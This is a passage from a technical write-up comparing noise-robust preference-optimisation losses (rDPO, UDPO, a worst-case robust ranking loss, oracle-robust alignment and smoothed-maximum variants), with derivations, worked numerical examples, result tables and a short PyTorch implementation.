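| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO has a large advantage over plain DPO. Its advantage over rDPO is much smaller, averaging 1.2 points with Llama, and the sampling error on such a difference in a single column is around 1.6 points. The average gap was wider with Qwen, where UDPO scored 79.4% and rDPO 74.5%. On UltraFeedback, UDPO led rDPO by about two points with both 8-billion-parameter models.

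Some of the gain over DPO is probably unrelated to flipped labels. IPO, a squared-error loss that aims for a fixed margin, doesn't use a flip rate, yet it scored 86.5% on the Reddit summaries with no added flips, level with UDPO and 14 points above DPO. Any loss that behaved differently from DPO on large margins might have done well there. The results at 40% flips are clearer evidence for noise correction, because IPO fell to 69.3% while the two corrected losses stayed above 77%.

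In a small human evaluation, UDPO also did better than DPO. Three annotators compared 100 answers from Qwen models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% flips, and the win rate over the starting model was 67.6% for UDPO and 62.6% for DPO. Wang and colleagues tested reward models by having each one pick the best of 20 answers. Across both datasets and all three noise levels, the Llama win rate averaged 79.4% with URM, 75.7% with the rDPO-style correction and 75.5% with the ordinary loss. URM kept its advantage after reinforcement learning. With Qwen on HH-RLHF at 40% flips, the policy trained against URM won 56.5% of comparisons, and the one trained against an ordinary reward model won 48.5%.

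All of these flips were independent of the pair. When Wang and colleagues made flips more common between responses with similar rewards, at an average rate of 40%, the methods stayed in the same order, with UDPO at 68.0%, rDPO at 63.7% and DPO at 56.4%. Xu and colleagues ran a harsher test. They scored pairs by features such as response length and flipped every pair above a threshold, which concentrated the errors in particular kinds of pair. With Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, rDPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 70.1% with no added flips to 47.7% with 40% flipped, which is worse than guessing. Conservative DPO scored 53.9% and plain DPO 51.9%.

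The likely reason is that most labels were wrong within the affected kinds of pair. A correction that assumes ε is below one half then pushes the model harder in the wrong direction. No single flip rate can repair such data, which is partly why there are methods that judge each label separately.

### When the flip rate is wrong

The assumed ε will never be exactly right. The table below uses the 90% example, where the true flip rate is 0.2. It shows the probability of preferring A that each loss would fit with unlimited labels for that pair.

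| Assumed ε | Conservative DPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.644 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.596 | no minimum | approaches 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.548 | no minimum | approaches 1 |

Underestimating ε is fairly safe, because rDPO and UDPO then make only part of the correction. If relabelling 300 pairs puts ε between 0.13 and 0.20, the fitted probability in this example is between 0.82 and 0.90, and even 0.82 is closer to the true probability than plain DPO's estimate.

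The rDPO and UDPO losses behave differently when ε is overestimated. Once the assumed ε exceeds the share of labels favouring B, here 26%, no true preference rate could have produced so few labels for B at that error rate. The average rDPO loss then falls without limit as the margin grows, even with unlimited labels. The UDPO loss levels off, but an infinite margin still minimises it.

Wang and colleagues argue that overestimating ε doesn't harm UDPO, and prove it for the case where careful annotators would all prefer the same response. The best margin is then infinite at the true flip rate, so assuming a higher rate doesn't change it. The proof doesn't cover cases where careful annotators would disagree. They recommend that practitioners use a = 0.8, which means ε = 0.444. At that setting, the best margin is infinite for any comparison where more than 55.6% of labels agree, so a 60–40 split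 among annotators has the same optimum as a unanimous vote, even if nobody makes an error.

The order of the two responses remains correct, which may be enough for many uses, but the model loses the difference between a narrow preference and an overwhelming one. An infinite margin would also override the penalty for drifting from the reference model, whatever the value of β. Training stops long before the margin becomes infinite, but it still pushes the margin in that direction.

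The experiments support a weaker version of the claim. The smallest value of a that Wang and colleagues tried was 0.4, equivalent to ε = 0.286, and UDPO still beat DPO on data with no added flips. But a model can raise its win rate by giving the more popular answer, and overconfidence barely affects that rate, so these tests could not have detected the main drawback.

Plain UDPO was also more sensitive to a than expected from the theory. Wang and colleagues point to its smaller gradients, which shrink as a rises, and recommend α-UDPO, which multiplies the loss by (1 + √a)/(1 − √a) to restore their maximum size to 1. That factor is 3 at a = 0.25 and about 18 at a = 0.8. In their tests, α-UDPO did best with larger values of a, and its average win rates were within half a point of UDPO's. It is not obvious why the rescaling should matter much, since they trained with AdamW. This optimiser already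 divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor should largely cancel.

### From pairs to rankings

A ranking can be wrong in K! − 1 ways, so a correction needs to say which wrong orderings are likely. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give an unbiased Plackett–Luce loss for the case where all wrong orderings are equally likely, though they tested only pairs. A change of variable makes their formula easier to read. Let ε now be the share of rankings that uniformly random orderings have replaced. One random ordering in K! is right by luck, so the share of wrong rankings is ε(1 − 1/K!), and the formula rearranges to

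$$L(\sigma) = \frac{\ell(\sigma) - \varepsilon\,\bar{\ell}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where ℓ(σ) is the fixed-ranking loss and the barred term is the mean loss over all K! orderings. The reason is short. On average, the fixed-ranking loss on noisy data equals (1 − ε) times the loss of the correct ordering plus ε times the mean, and solving for the loss of the correct ordering gives the formula.

For responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, the losses of the six possible rankings average 2.325. If the annotator ranked them ABC, the loss is 0.721, and with ε = 0.2 the corrected loss is (0.721 − 0.2 × 2.325)/0.8 = 0.320. With two responses, the formula reduces to rDPO with a flip rate of ε/2 (0.1 in this example), because a random ordering of two responses is right half the time.

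The mean loss over all orderings can be computed from subsets of the responses, because the responses not yet ranked at each stage of the Plackett–Luce model form a random subset. It equals the average log-sum-exp of the scores over subsets of each size, added across sizes, minus the sum of all the scores. For eight responses, this takes 255 subsets instead of 40,320 orderings.

The corrected list loss has the same weakness as rDPO. If the scores spread to 20, 10 and 0, it falls to about −4.2, and it keeps falling as they spread further. The likelihood approach behind UDPO avoids this, and it extends to lists just as easily, although none of these three papers derives or tests the result:

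$$L(\sigma) = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,P(\sigma) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K!}\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero and needs no sum over orderings. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the probability that the ranking is not a random replacement. In the example, that multiplier is 0.92 for ABC and 0.37 for CBA, the ordering that most contradicts the scores. Both list formulas still depend on errors being uniformly random, which they aren't when annotators swap near-tied responses or habitually put the longest answer first.

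Subtracting a share of the mean loss also makes the model more confident. The mean loss is smallest when all the scores are equal, so subtracting it drives the scores apart. For the ranking ABC, the correction changes the push on A from +0.335 to +0.552 and the push on C from −0.359 to −0.561. The robust ranking loss, designed for errors with an unknown pattern, keeps the scores closer together because it adds a share of the largest loss.

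## Guarding against the worst ordering

A correction for random errors is only as good as its error model. The robust ranking loss developed by Wu and colleagues doesn't need one. They assume only that each recorded ranking deserves slightly less than full trust, and they plan for the case where the remaining doubt falls in the worst possible way.

### What the adversary may change

For a single prompt, the annotator's ranking σ* is a distribution with probability 1 on one ordering and 0 on all the others. Wu and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace it with any distribution P over the K! orderings that is within total-variation distance ρ of it. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. If the annotator's ranking is ABC and the adversary moves 0.05 of its probability to other orderings, the differences add up to 0.10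 and the distance is 0.05. The radius ρ is therefore the most probability that the adversary can move, whichever orderings receive it.

The robust ranking loss is the highest average Plackett–Luce loss that the adversary can produce:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}} = \max_{P(\sigma^*)\,\ge\,1-\rho}\ \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma)\,\ell(\sigma)$$

This maximum is easy to find. The average is linear in the probabilities, so the adversary can never do better than to put all the moved probability on the ordering with the highest loss. Moving less than ρ never helps either, because the highest loss is at least as large as the loss of the observed ordering. This leaves

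$$L_{\mathrm{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^*) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma)$$

which mixes the fixed-ranking loss with the worst-case loss. At ρ = 0 it is the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss. At ρ = 1 the annotator's ranking drops out of the formula, and the best the model can do is to give every response the same score.

### Finding the worst ordering by sorting

The worst ordering always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so sorting the responses by score is enough to compute the worst-case loss, without searching all K! orderings.

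The proof works by swapping neighbouring responses in the ordering. The Plackett–Luce loss subtracts every response's score once, whatever the ordering, so these subtractions can't affect which ordering is worst. The rest of the loss is a sum of logs, one for each place in the list. Each is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the scores from that place down.

Now take two neighbours in places t and t + 1, with scores a and b, where a is larger, and swap them. The totals that start at place t or earlier include both responses before and after the swap, so they don't change. The totals that start below place t + 1 include neither. Only the total that starts at place t + 1 changes. If R is the sum of the exponentials of everything below the pair, this total goes from exp(b) + R to exp(a) + R, and the loss rises by

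$$\log\frac{e^{a}+R}{e^{b}+R} > 0$$

Whenever a higher-scored response is ranked directly above a lower-scored one, swapping them raises the loss. Repeating these swaps turns any ordering into one that runs from the lowest score to the highest, so no ordering has a higher loss than that one. Swapping responses with tied scores doesn't change the loss.

In the running example, A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. One series of swaps goes from ABC, with a loss of 0.721, to BAC (1.535), then BCA (3.535), then CBA (3.721), which is the worst ordering. With ρ = 0.05, the robust ranking loss for the observed ranking ABC is 0.95 × 0.721 + 0.05 × 3.721 = 0.871.

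In PyTorch, the loss takes a few lines. The input `g` holds the scores in the annotator's order, best first:

```python
def pl_loss(g):
    totals = torch.logcumsumexp(g.flip(-1), dim=-1).flip(-1)
    return (totals - g).sum(-1)

def robust_loss(g, rho):
    worst = g.sort(dim=-1).values      # lowest score first
    return (1 - rho) * pl_loss(g) + rho * pl_loss(worst)
```

Most of the compute in training goes to scoring the K responses with the model. Both terms use the same scores, so the robust loss adds almost no compute.

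The worst ordering depends only on the model's current scores, not on the annotator's ranking, and it changes during training whenever two scores cross. At a crossing, the loss is continuous but has a kink, where its slope jumps. All scores are zero at the first step, so every ordering ties. Wu and colleagues prove that any tie-breaking rule gives a valid subgradient (the substitute for a gradient at a kink), so ties don't invalidate the theory. Replacing the maximum with a smoothed version removes the kinks.

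### What the theory guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove their training guarantees for log-linear policies. Such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where θ holds the parameters and ψ is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response. They also assume that the set of possible responses is finite, the features are bounded, and the parameters lie in a ball of radius B.

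Under these assumptions, every difference between two scores is linear in θ. The log of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so the Plackett–Luce loss of each ordering is convex. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, and so is a weighted average of them. With a fixed dataset, every local minimum of the robust ranking loss is therefore a global minimum.

Convexity gives a standard convergence rate. After T steps of stochastic subgradient descent, which pulls the parameters back into the ball whenever they leave it, the expected loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most

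$$\frac{2B\sqrt{4K^2+v}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

for features of length at most 1, where v is the variance from sampling mini-batches. Halving the excess takes four times as many steps, and so, roughly, does doubling the list length. The radius doesn't appear, because each step uses a weighted average of two Plackett–Luce gradients and the same bound applies to both. Wu and colleagues compare this with the guarantee for an earlier distributionally robust version of DPO, under which halving the excess takes about sixteen times as much data. Both results are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't show that one method trains faster than the other.

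A real language model is not log-linear, since training changes its features as well as its final weights. The loss is still convex in the scores, so we can work out which scores minimize it for a single list, but training is not guaranteed to reach them.

### The effect on a single pair

With two responses, the loss reduces to something familiar. There are only two orderings, and their DPO losses differ by exactly Δ, the margin in favour of the response labelled better: ℓ(−Δ) − ℓ(Δ) = Δ. So the robust ranking loss is

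$$L_{\mathrm{rob}} = \ell(\Delta) + \rho\,\max(0,\Delta)$$

If the model already orders the pair as labelled, Δ is positive and the worst-case loss is (1 − ρ)ℓ(Δ) + ρℓ(−Δ), which is conservative DPO with ε = ρ. If the model contradicts the label, the worst-case loss is ℓ(Δ), the plain DPO loss.

The best margin for a labelled pair is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same as for conservative DPO. It is 2.94 at ρ = 0.05 and 2.20 at ρ = 0.10. Once ρ reaches one half, the best margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

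The table compares the push on the margin with ρ and ε both set to 0.05.

| Loss | Push at Δ = −4 | Push at Δ = −1 | Push at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.932 | 0.681 | 0.219 | −0.032 |
| Robust ranking loss | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.219 | −0.032 |
| UDPO | 0.240 | 0.606 | 0.250 | 0.017 |

At Δ = −4, where the label is probably wrong, UDPO cuts the update to about a quarter of DPO's, but the robust ranking loss leaves it at full strength. The robust ranking loss limits how confident the model can become and does not discount suspicious labels.

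The cap is also fairly loose. At ρ = 0.05, a model that memorises a wrong label stops only once it gives the wrong preference a probability of 95%. This corresponds to a margin of 2.94, which at β = 0.05 means that training has changed the log of the two responses' probability ratio by 59. Plain DPO has no limit, so even a loose cap may help in long training runs. But anyone with only pairs can get nearly the same behaviour by turning on conservative DPO in an existing library.

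### The effect on a longer list

Longer lists follow the same pattern. The robust ranking loss equals the fixed-ranking loss plus a penalty, which is ρ times the gap between the worst-case loss and the fixed-ranking loss. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and ρ = 0.05:

| Observed ordering | Fixed-ranking loss | Penalty | Robust ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.721 | 0.150 | 0.871 |
| BAC | 1.535 | 0.109 | 1.644 |
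| ACB | 1.721 | 0.100 | 1.821 |
| CAB | 2.721 | 0.050 | 2.771 |
| BCA | 3.535 | 0.009 | 3.544 |
| CBA | 3.721 | 0 | 3.721 |

The penalty is largest for the ranking that the model agrees with and falls to zero for the ranking that reverses the model's order. It differs from the sum of the pairwise penalties. Applying the two-response formula to A and B, B and C, and A and C would add ρ × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.2 for the ranking ABC, compared with 0.15 here.

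For ABC, the push on A falls from +0.335 to +0.248, and the push on C shrinks from −0.359 to −0.296. If training could adjust these three scores freely, it would stop with A ahead of B by 2.30 and B ahead of C by 2.99, whereas the fixed-ranking loss would keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely.

Suppose instead that the annotator puts the worst response first by mistake and returns CAB. The fixed-ranking loss pushes C up with a strength of 0.910, and so does the robust ranking loss, whatever the value of ρ, because CAB and the worst ordering, CBA, both begin with C, and C plays no part in the later choices. The robust loss changes only how the downward push is divided between A and B. The same holds for a list of any length if the response wrongly placed first is the one with the lowest score. If the robust loss helps against such errors, it must be mostly by stopping the scores from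 spreading too far on other rankings, or on this one after the model has learned it.

A very large radius ρ stops the model from learning anything, because the best fit is then to give every response the same score. This happens once ρ reaches 5/9 (about 0.56) with three responses, or 13/22 (about 0.59) with four. The radii in Wu and colleagues' main experiments are far smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10.

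### Arguments for and against planning for the worst

The main argument for this design is that it needs only one number, ρ, and no model of how the errors arise. If the true distribution over orderings of a list gives the observed ranking a probability of at least 1 − ρ, the true expected loss on that list can't exceed the robust ranking loss, however the remaining probability is spread.

The robust ranking loss also fails more safely. Setting ε too high can make rDPO and UDPO drive the scores apart without limit, whereas setting ρ too high makes the robust ranking loss pull them together, keeping the model closer to the reference model than it should be. A developer who is unsure about the error rate may well prefer an overly cautious model to an overconfident one.

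However, this guarantee applies to each list separately, and labelling errors usually aren't spread evenly across lists. If one ranking in twenty is completely wrong and the rest are right, the set with ρ = 0.05 doesn't cover the wrong ones, because the adversary would have to move all of the probability on those lists and none on the others. The loss treats every ranking as slightly uncertain to the same degree, so it is better suited to a dataset where each annotator might have answered slightly differently on another day than to one with a few very bad labels.

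Full reversal is also an implausible mistake. Annotators who confuse two similar answers do not usually rank the whole list backwards. In the example, replacing the correct ranking ABC with a different one raises the loss by the following amounts:

| Kind of error | Average increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Swapping A and B | 0.81 |
| Mallows noise with φ = 0.5, counting only wrong rankings | 1.53 |
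| A uniformly random ordering | 1.60 |
| Moving C to first place | 2.00 |
| Full reversal | 3.00 |

Under Mallows noise, each further misordered pair makes a ranking half as likely, so the adversary overstates the harm of an error by a factor of about two. One way to allow for this is to set ρ below the real error rate. With these scores, the penalty at ρ = 0.05 is large enough to cover A and B being swapped in 18% of rankings, or C being ranked first in 7.5%.

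The overstatement grows with list length. When the scores are one unit apart and the annotator's ranking matches their order, reversing the list raises the loss by K(K − 1)/2, which is 3 for three responses, 6 for four and 28 for eight. Swapping two neighbours never adds more than 1. With ρ fixed at 0.05, the penalty grows from 21% of the fixed-ranking loss at K = 3 to 47% at K = 8, so a radius that works for short lists may be too large for long ones.

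Planning for the worst ordering doesn't solve systematic bias either. If most annotators rank the longest answer first regardless of quality, the model will still learn that preference, though slightly less strongly.

### The pairwise predecessor

The robust ranking loss builds on oracle-robust online alignment, a method for pairs of responses. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, study online training, where the model being trained writes the responses and an annotator or reward model, which they call the oracle, compares them. Online training can make a biased oracle more harmful. If the oracle favours wordy answers, the model writes more of them, and the next round of comparisons is between wordier answers. They start from SAIL, an earlier method that combines fitting a reward model and updating the policy in a single loss.

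If the oracle prefers A to B with probability p, their adversary can change that probability to anything between p − ρ and p + ρ. The expected loss on the pair is pℓ(Δ) + (1 − p)ℓ(−Δ), where Δ is now A's score minus B's, and lowering p by ρ adds ρΔ to it. The adversary lowers p when Δ is positive and raises it when Δ is negative, so the penalty is always ρ|Δ|. The full objective is the SAIL loss plus ρ times the average size of the margin.

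This is close to the robust ranking loss at K = 2, but not identical. Wu and colleagues start from a single recorded label, which the adversary can only weaken, so the penalty applies only when the model agrees with the label. Li and colleagues apply the penalty to every pair because they start from a probability, which can move up or down. On a pair with Δ = −4 relative to the label, their loss pushes towards the label with a strength of 1.032 at ρ = 0.05, more than plain DPO does.

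The two penalties also give slightly different fits when many annotators label the same pair. The table shows the probability of preferring A that minimizing each loss would give with unlimited labels, for ρ = ε = 0.05.

| Share of labels for A | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust ranking loss | Oracle-robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 0.74 | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.690 |
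| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.550 |
| 0.52 | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Suppose a share q of the labels, more than half, favor A. The learned preference for A is then q(1 − ρ) under the robust ranking loss and q − ρ under the oracle-robust loss. If that value falls below one half, the result is an exact tie, so a narrow majority counts as no preference. None of the losses in the table removes the effect of random flips. If the 0.74 came from a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 0.2, both robust losses would give values further from 90% than DPO does.

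Li and colleagues assume that each of the oracle's preference probabilities is more than ρ away from 0 and 1, because otherwise the adversary could push it outside the valid range. At ρ = 0.05, this rules out any pair whose true rewards differ by 2.94 or more. If the adversary instead had to stop at 0 and 1, it could only weaken a label recorded with certainty, and the loss for that pair would be exactly the robust ranking loss at K = 2.

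With online sampling, unlike with a fixed dataset, the penalty can shrink as the model becomes more confident. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible responses and one parameter, where the penalty is proportional to 2|θ|p(1 − p), with p the probability of writing the first response. The factor 2p(1 − p) is the chance that two samples differ. As θ grows from zero, the penalty rises until θ is about 1.5 and then falls, because the model nearly always writes the same response and two samples rarely differ. They use the example to show that the penalty is not convex, but it also means that the penalty is a weak safeguard against a model that is already very sure of one answer.

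Without convexity, the proof guarantees only that training converges near a point where the loss is almost flat, which may not be the best point. It again assumes log-linear policies, although the formula for the penalty does not. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for lists that the model generates during training. Their bound on the number of samples grows roughly with the sixth power of the list length, K, so moving from pairs to lists of four multiplies it by at least 64. Actual training may need far fewer samples.

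Li and colleagues tested their loss on a small simulated problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a seven-parameter policy. They biased the oracle by up to 0.075 towards responses with an irrelevant stylistic feature wherever that feature conflicted with true quality. The robust version had a lower worst-case loss than plain SAIL in all ten runs (on average, 0.6932 vs. 0.6960). Under the unbiased oracle, its loss was slightly higher than plain SAIL's (0.6931 vs. 0.6923).

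These results are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. A model that assigns equal probability to either response being preferred in every pair has a loss of 0.6931, the log of 2. The average log-ratio gap between responses fell from 0.493 to 0.0025, so the robust policy was almost identical to the reference policy. It resisted the biased oracle because it learned almost nothing from it. Plain SAIL hadn't learned much either. The test confirms that the penalty limits sensitivity to the oracle, but not that the resulting model is useful.

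### Other uncertainty sets

If full reversal is too pessimistic, the natural remedy is to limit the adversary to orderings close to the observed one. Wu and colleagues leave richer uncertainty sets to future work. The Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two orderings rank differently, is a suitable measure of closeness. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) notes that this distance equals the smallest number of swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one ordering into the other.

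Suppose the adversary can move probability only to orderings one adjacent swap away. A list of K responses has K − 1 of these, and the formula from the sorting proof gives the change in loss for each from running totals the program has already computed. Starting from ABC, swapping A and B adds 0.81 and swapping B and C adds 1.0. The adversary therefore chooses ACB, and at ρ = 0.05 the loss is 0.721 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.771, compared with 0.871 for the full set of orderings. The penalty can't exceed ρ times the largest gap between neighbouring scores, so unlike the full penalty, it doesn't grow with the length of the list.

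This smaller set suits near-tie swaps but leaves out top-rank errors, since moving the last response to first place takes K − 1 swaps. Allowing two swaps from ABC brings in BCA, whose loss is almost as high as that of CBA, so with three responses a two-swap limit gives nearly the same worst-case loss as no limit. Longer lists allow more intermediate limits. Sorting no longer finds the worst ordering when the limit is two or more swaps, but with four responses a program can check all 24 orderings.

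Another option is to count distance against the adversary's allowance, so that moving probability to an ordering three swaps away uses three times as much of it as moving the same probability one swap away. This is a Wasserstein distance, with the distance between orderings measured in swaps. Li and colleagues describe their set for pairs as a Wasserstein ball, but a pair has only two orderings, one swap apart, so the choice between the two distances matters only with three or more responses. From ABC, the most damaging choice per swap is BCA, which adds 2.81 for two swaps, while CBA adds 3.0 for three.

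*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lets the adversary change estimated rewards instead of labels. It can lower each response's reward by up to κ, which is larger for responses that appear in few comparisons. The best policy under the worst rewards the adversary can choose is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. A developer can therefore apply the correction to a finished model without retraining it. In a simulated grid world with uneven data, the correction raised the average return by 6.9% over DPO and cut constraint violations by 73%. On HH-RLHF, a related reweighting left the accuracy of a small language model at 58%.

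That approach addresses sparse data more than wrong labels. If the only data for a prompt is one complete ranking, every ranked response appears in the same number of comparisons. Then κ is the same for all of them, the rescaling cancels it, and their relative probabilities don't change.

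## Replacing the worst ordering with a smoothed maximum

The worst-case loss has a kink wherever two responses tie, because the worst ordering changes there. Suppose A has a score of 2 and C has 0, while B's score rises from 1 to 3. The worst ordering is CBA while B's score is below A's, and CAB once it is above. When the two scores tie, the slope of the loss with respect to B's score jumps from −0.03 to 0.97.

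The slope always jumps by 1 when the two highest-scored responses cross. When a lower pair crosses at a shared score s, the slope jumps by exp(s)/(exp(s) + R), where R is the sum of the exponentials of all the higher scores. This jump is at most one half. For example, it is 0.12 if B and C tie at 0 and A scores 2. The robust ranking loss multiplies the jump by ρ, so at ρ = 0.05 a crossing of two responses changes the slope by at most 0.05. Copies of the same response, which can occur when a model writes its own lists, always tie but cause no kink, because their scores are equal for all parameter values.

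Kinks this small are unlikely to affect optimisation. They complicate proofs, though, because a function has no second derivative at a kink, so Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation in one of their proofs. They train with exact sorting, so their method has no temperature to set. A developer who wants a loss without kinks could train on the smooth version instead, but this would add some bias and require more computation.

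### A sum over all the orderings

The smoothed maximum is

$$M_\tau = \tau\log\sum_{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(\sigma)}{\tau}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all K! orderings and the temperature τ is a positive number. The exponentials exaggerate differences between losses, so the largest losses dominate the sum, and they dominate it more when τ is small.

A short argument bounds the error. Write m for the worst-case loss and take exp(m/τ) outside the sum:

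$$M_\tau = m + \tau\log\sum_{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(\sigma)-m}{\tau}\right)$$

No loss exceeds m, so every term in the new sum is at most 1, and the term for the worst ordering is exactly 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and K!, which gives

$$0 \le M_\tau - m \le \tau\log K!$$

The middle term is the smoothing bias. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same bound, with log M in place of log K!, for the maximum of any M numbers.

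Putting the smoothed maximum into the robust ranking loss gives

$$L_\tau = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^*) + \rho\,M_\tau$$

Only the second term has changed, so this loss exceeds the exact one by between 0 and ρτ log K!.

In the running example, the six orderings have losses between 0.721 and 3.721. At τ = 1, the exponentials of these losses sum to 103.06, so the smoothed maximum is log 103.06 = 4.635. Its bias is 0.914, about half the upper bound of τ log 6 = 1.792. At τ = 0.1, the smoothed maximum is 3.735, and its bias is 0.014, compared with an upper bound of 0.179. With ρ = 0.05 and the observed ranking ABC, smoothing raises the robust ranking loss from 0.871 to 0.917 at τ = 1, and by less than 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

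A program should compute the second formula rather than the first. At τ = 0.01, the exponential of 3.721/0.01 is about 10^161, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. The second formula subtracts the largest loss before exponentiating, which keeps every exponential between 0 and 1.

### The gradient and the curvature

The gradient of the smoothed maximum is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate orderings:

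$$\nabla M_\tau = \sum_\sigma w_\sigma \nabla\ell(\sigma), \qquad w_\sigma = \frac{\exp(\ell(\sigma)/\tau)}{\sum_{\sigma'}\exp(\ell(\sigma')/\tau)}$$

Exact sorting puts all the weight on the worst ordering. In the example, at τ = 0.1, CBA has 87% of the weight and BCA has nearly all the rest. At τ = 1, CBA has 40%, BCA 33% and CAB 15%, while the annotator's ranking ABC has 2%. The table shows the resulting push on each score, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to that score. The last row shows the push from the mean loss over all six orderings.

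| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | −1.396 | +0.486 | +0.910 |
| Smoothed, τ = 0.1 | −1.416 | +0.522 | +0.894 |
| Smoothed, τ = 1 | −1.132 | +0.352 | +0.780 |
| Smoothed, τ = 10 | −0.608 | +0.112 | +0.495 |
| Mean loss | −0.536 | +0.089 | +0.447 |

The robust ranking loss restrains confidence by pushing the highest score down and the other two up, as every row shows. At τ = 10, though, the push on A is less than half as strong as with exact sorting, so raising τ with ρ fixed weakens the protection as well as smoothing the loss. Because ρ multiplies these pushes, the effect on the whole loss is modest when the radius ρ is small. With ρ = 0.05 and the ranking ABC, for example, the total push on A is +0.248 with exact sorting and +0.261 at τ = 1.

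Differentiating again gives two terms. One is the weighted average of the curvatures of the separate losses. The other is 1/τ times the covariance of their gradients, which measures how much the orderings disagree about which way to move the parameters. For log-linear policies with β = 1 and features of length at most 1, Wu and colleagues show that the curvature in any direction lies between 0 and

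$$K + \frac{4K^2}{\tau}$$

With three responses and β = 1, the upper limit is 39 at τ = 1 and 363 at τ = 0.1. The limit is proportional to β², so it is 400 times smaller at β = 0.05.

Lists of two show where this curvature comes from. If Δ is again the margin in favour of the response labelled better, the smoothed loss is

$$L_\tau = \ell(\Delta) + \rho\,\tau\log\!\left(1+e^{\Delta/\tau}\right)$$

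The second term of the exact version is ρ max(0, Δ), which has a corner at zero. Smoothing rounds the corner over a width of a few τ, and the curvature at zero becomes ρ/(4τ). Plain DPO has a curvature of 1/4 there, so the smoothed term bends more sharply than DPO only when τ is smaller than ρ.

High curvature makes gradient descent unstable unless its steps are short. *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a different problem, in which one item precedes another only if it is ahead on all d hidden dimensions. The method replaces the smallest of the d leads with a smoothed minimum, which errs by up to τ log d, where τ is the temperature. A large τ weakens the guarantee that the method recovers the right order, and a very small τ can make the gradients ill-conditioned.

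### Why the bias affects training

The bias reaches its upper bound, τ log K!, when all the scores tie, because every ordering then has a loss of log K! and every term in the factored sum is 1. The scores are tied when training starts, so with three responses and τ = 1, the smoothed maximum starts at 3.584, twice the true worst-case loss of 1.792.

A constant bias would have no effect on training, but this one changes as the scores change:

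| Scores of A, B and C | Bias at τ = 0.1 | Bias at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.179 | 1.792 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.014 | 0.914 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.029 | 0.727 |
| Very far apart | 0.069 | 0.693 |

At τ = 1, the bias shrinks as the scores spread out. For a confident model, this smaller bias offsets part of what the penalty adds, so the pull on A is weaker than with exact sorting.

At τ = 0.1, the bias falls and then rises. When A's score is far above the others, A dominates every sum of exponentials that includes it. CBA and BCA, which both put A last, then have almost the same loss, however far apart B and C are. Both contribute almost equally to the smoothed maximum, so the bias approaches τ log 2. The push on A at τ = 0.1 is slightly stronger than the exact one because raising A's score brings these two losses closer together, which increases the bias.

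In a list of K responses, (K − 1)! orderings put the top response last, so the bias approaches τ log (K − 1)! once that response scores far above the others. The gradients of these orderings' losses also become nearly identical, so the bias settles to a constant and stops affecting training. Smoothing therefore distorts training mostly on lists whose scores are still close together, which includes every list early in training.

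### Averaging over orderings instead of summing

Some researchers prefer to divide the sum by the number of terms:

$$\bar{M}_\tau = \tau\log\left[\frac{1}{K!}\sum_\sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(\sigma)}{\tau}\right)\right] = M_\tau - \tau\log K!$$

This averaged version never exceeds the worst-case loss and is at most τ log K! below it. It equals the worst-case loss when all the scores tie, which is when the summed version has its largest error. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call it mellowmax and prove that it approaches the maximum at one extreme of its parameter and the mean at the other. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021) use the same formula, which they call LogAvgExp, to combine features in image networks.

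| Temperature | Summed version | Averaged version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.735 | 3.556 |
| 0.5 | 4.031 | 3.135 |
| 1 | 4.635 | 2.844 |
| 10 | 20.302 | 2.385 |

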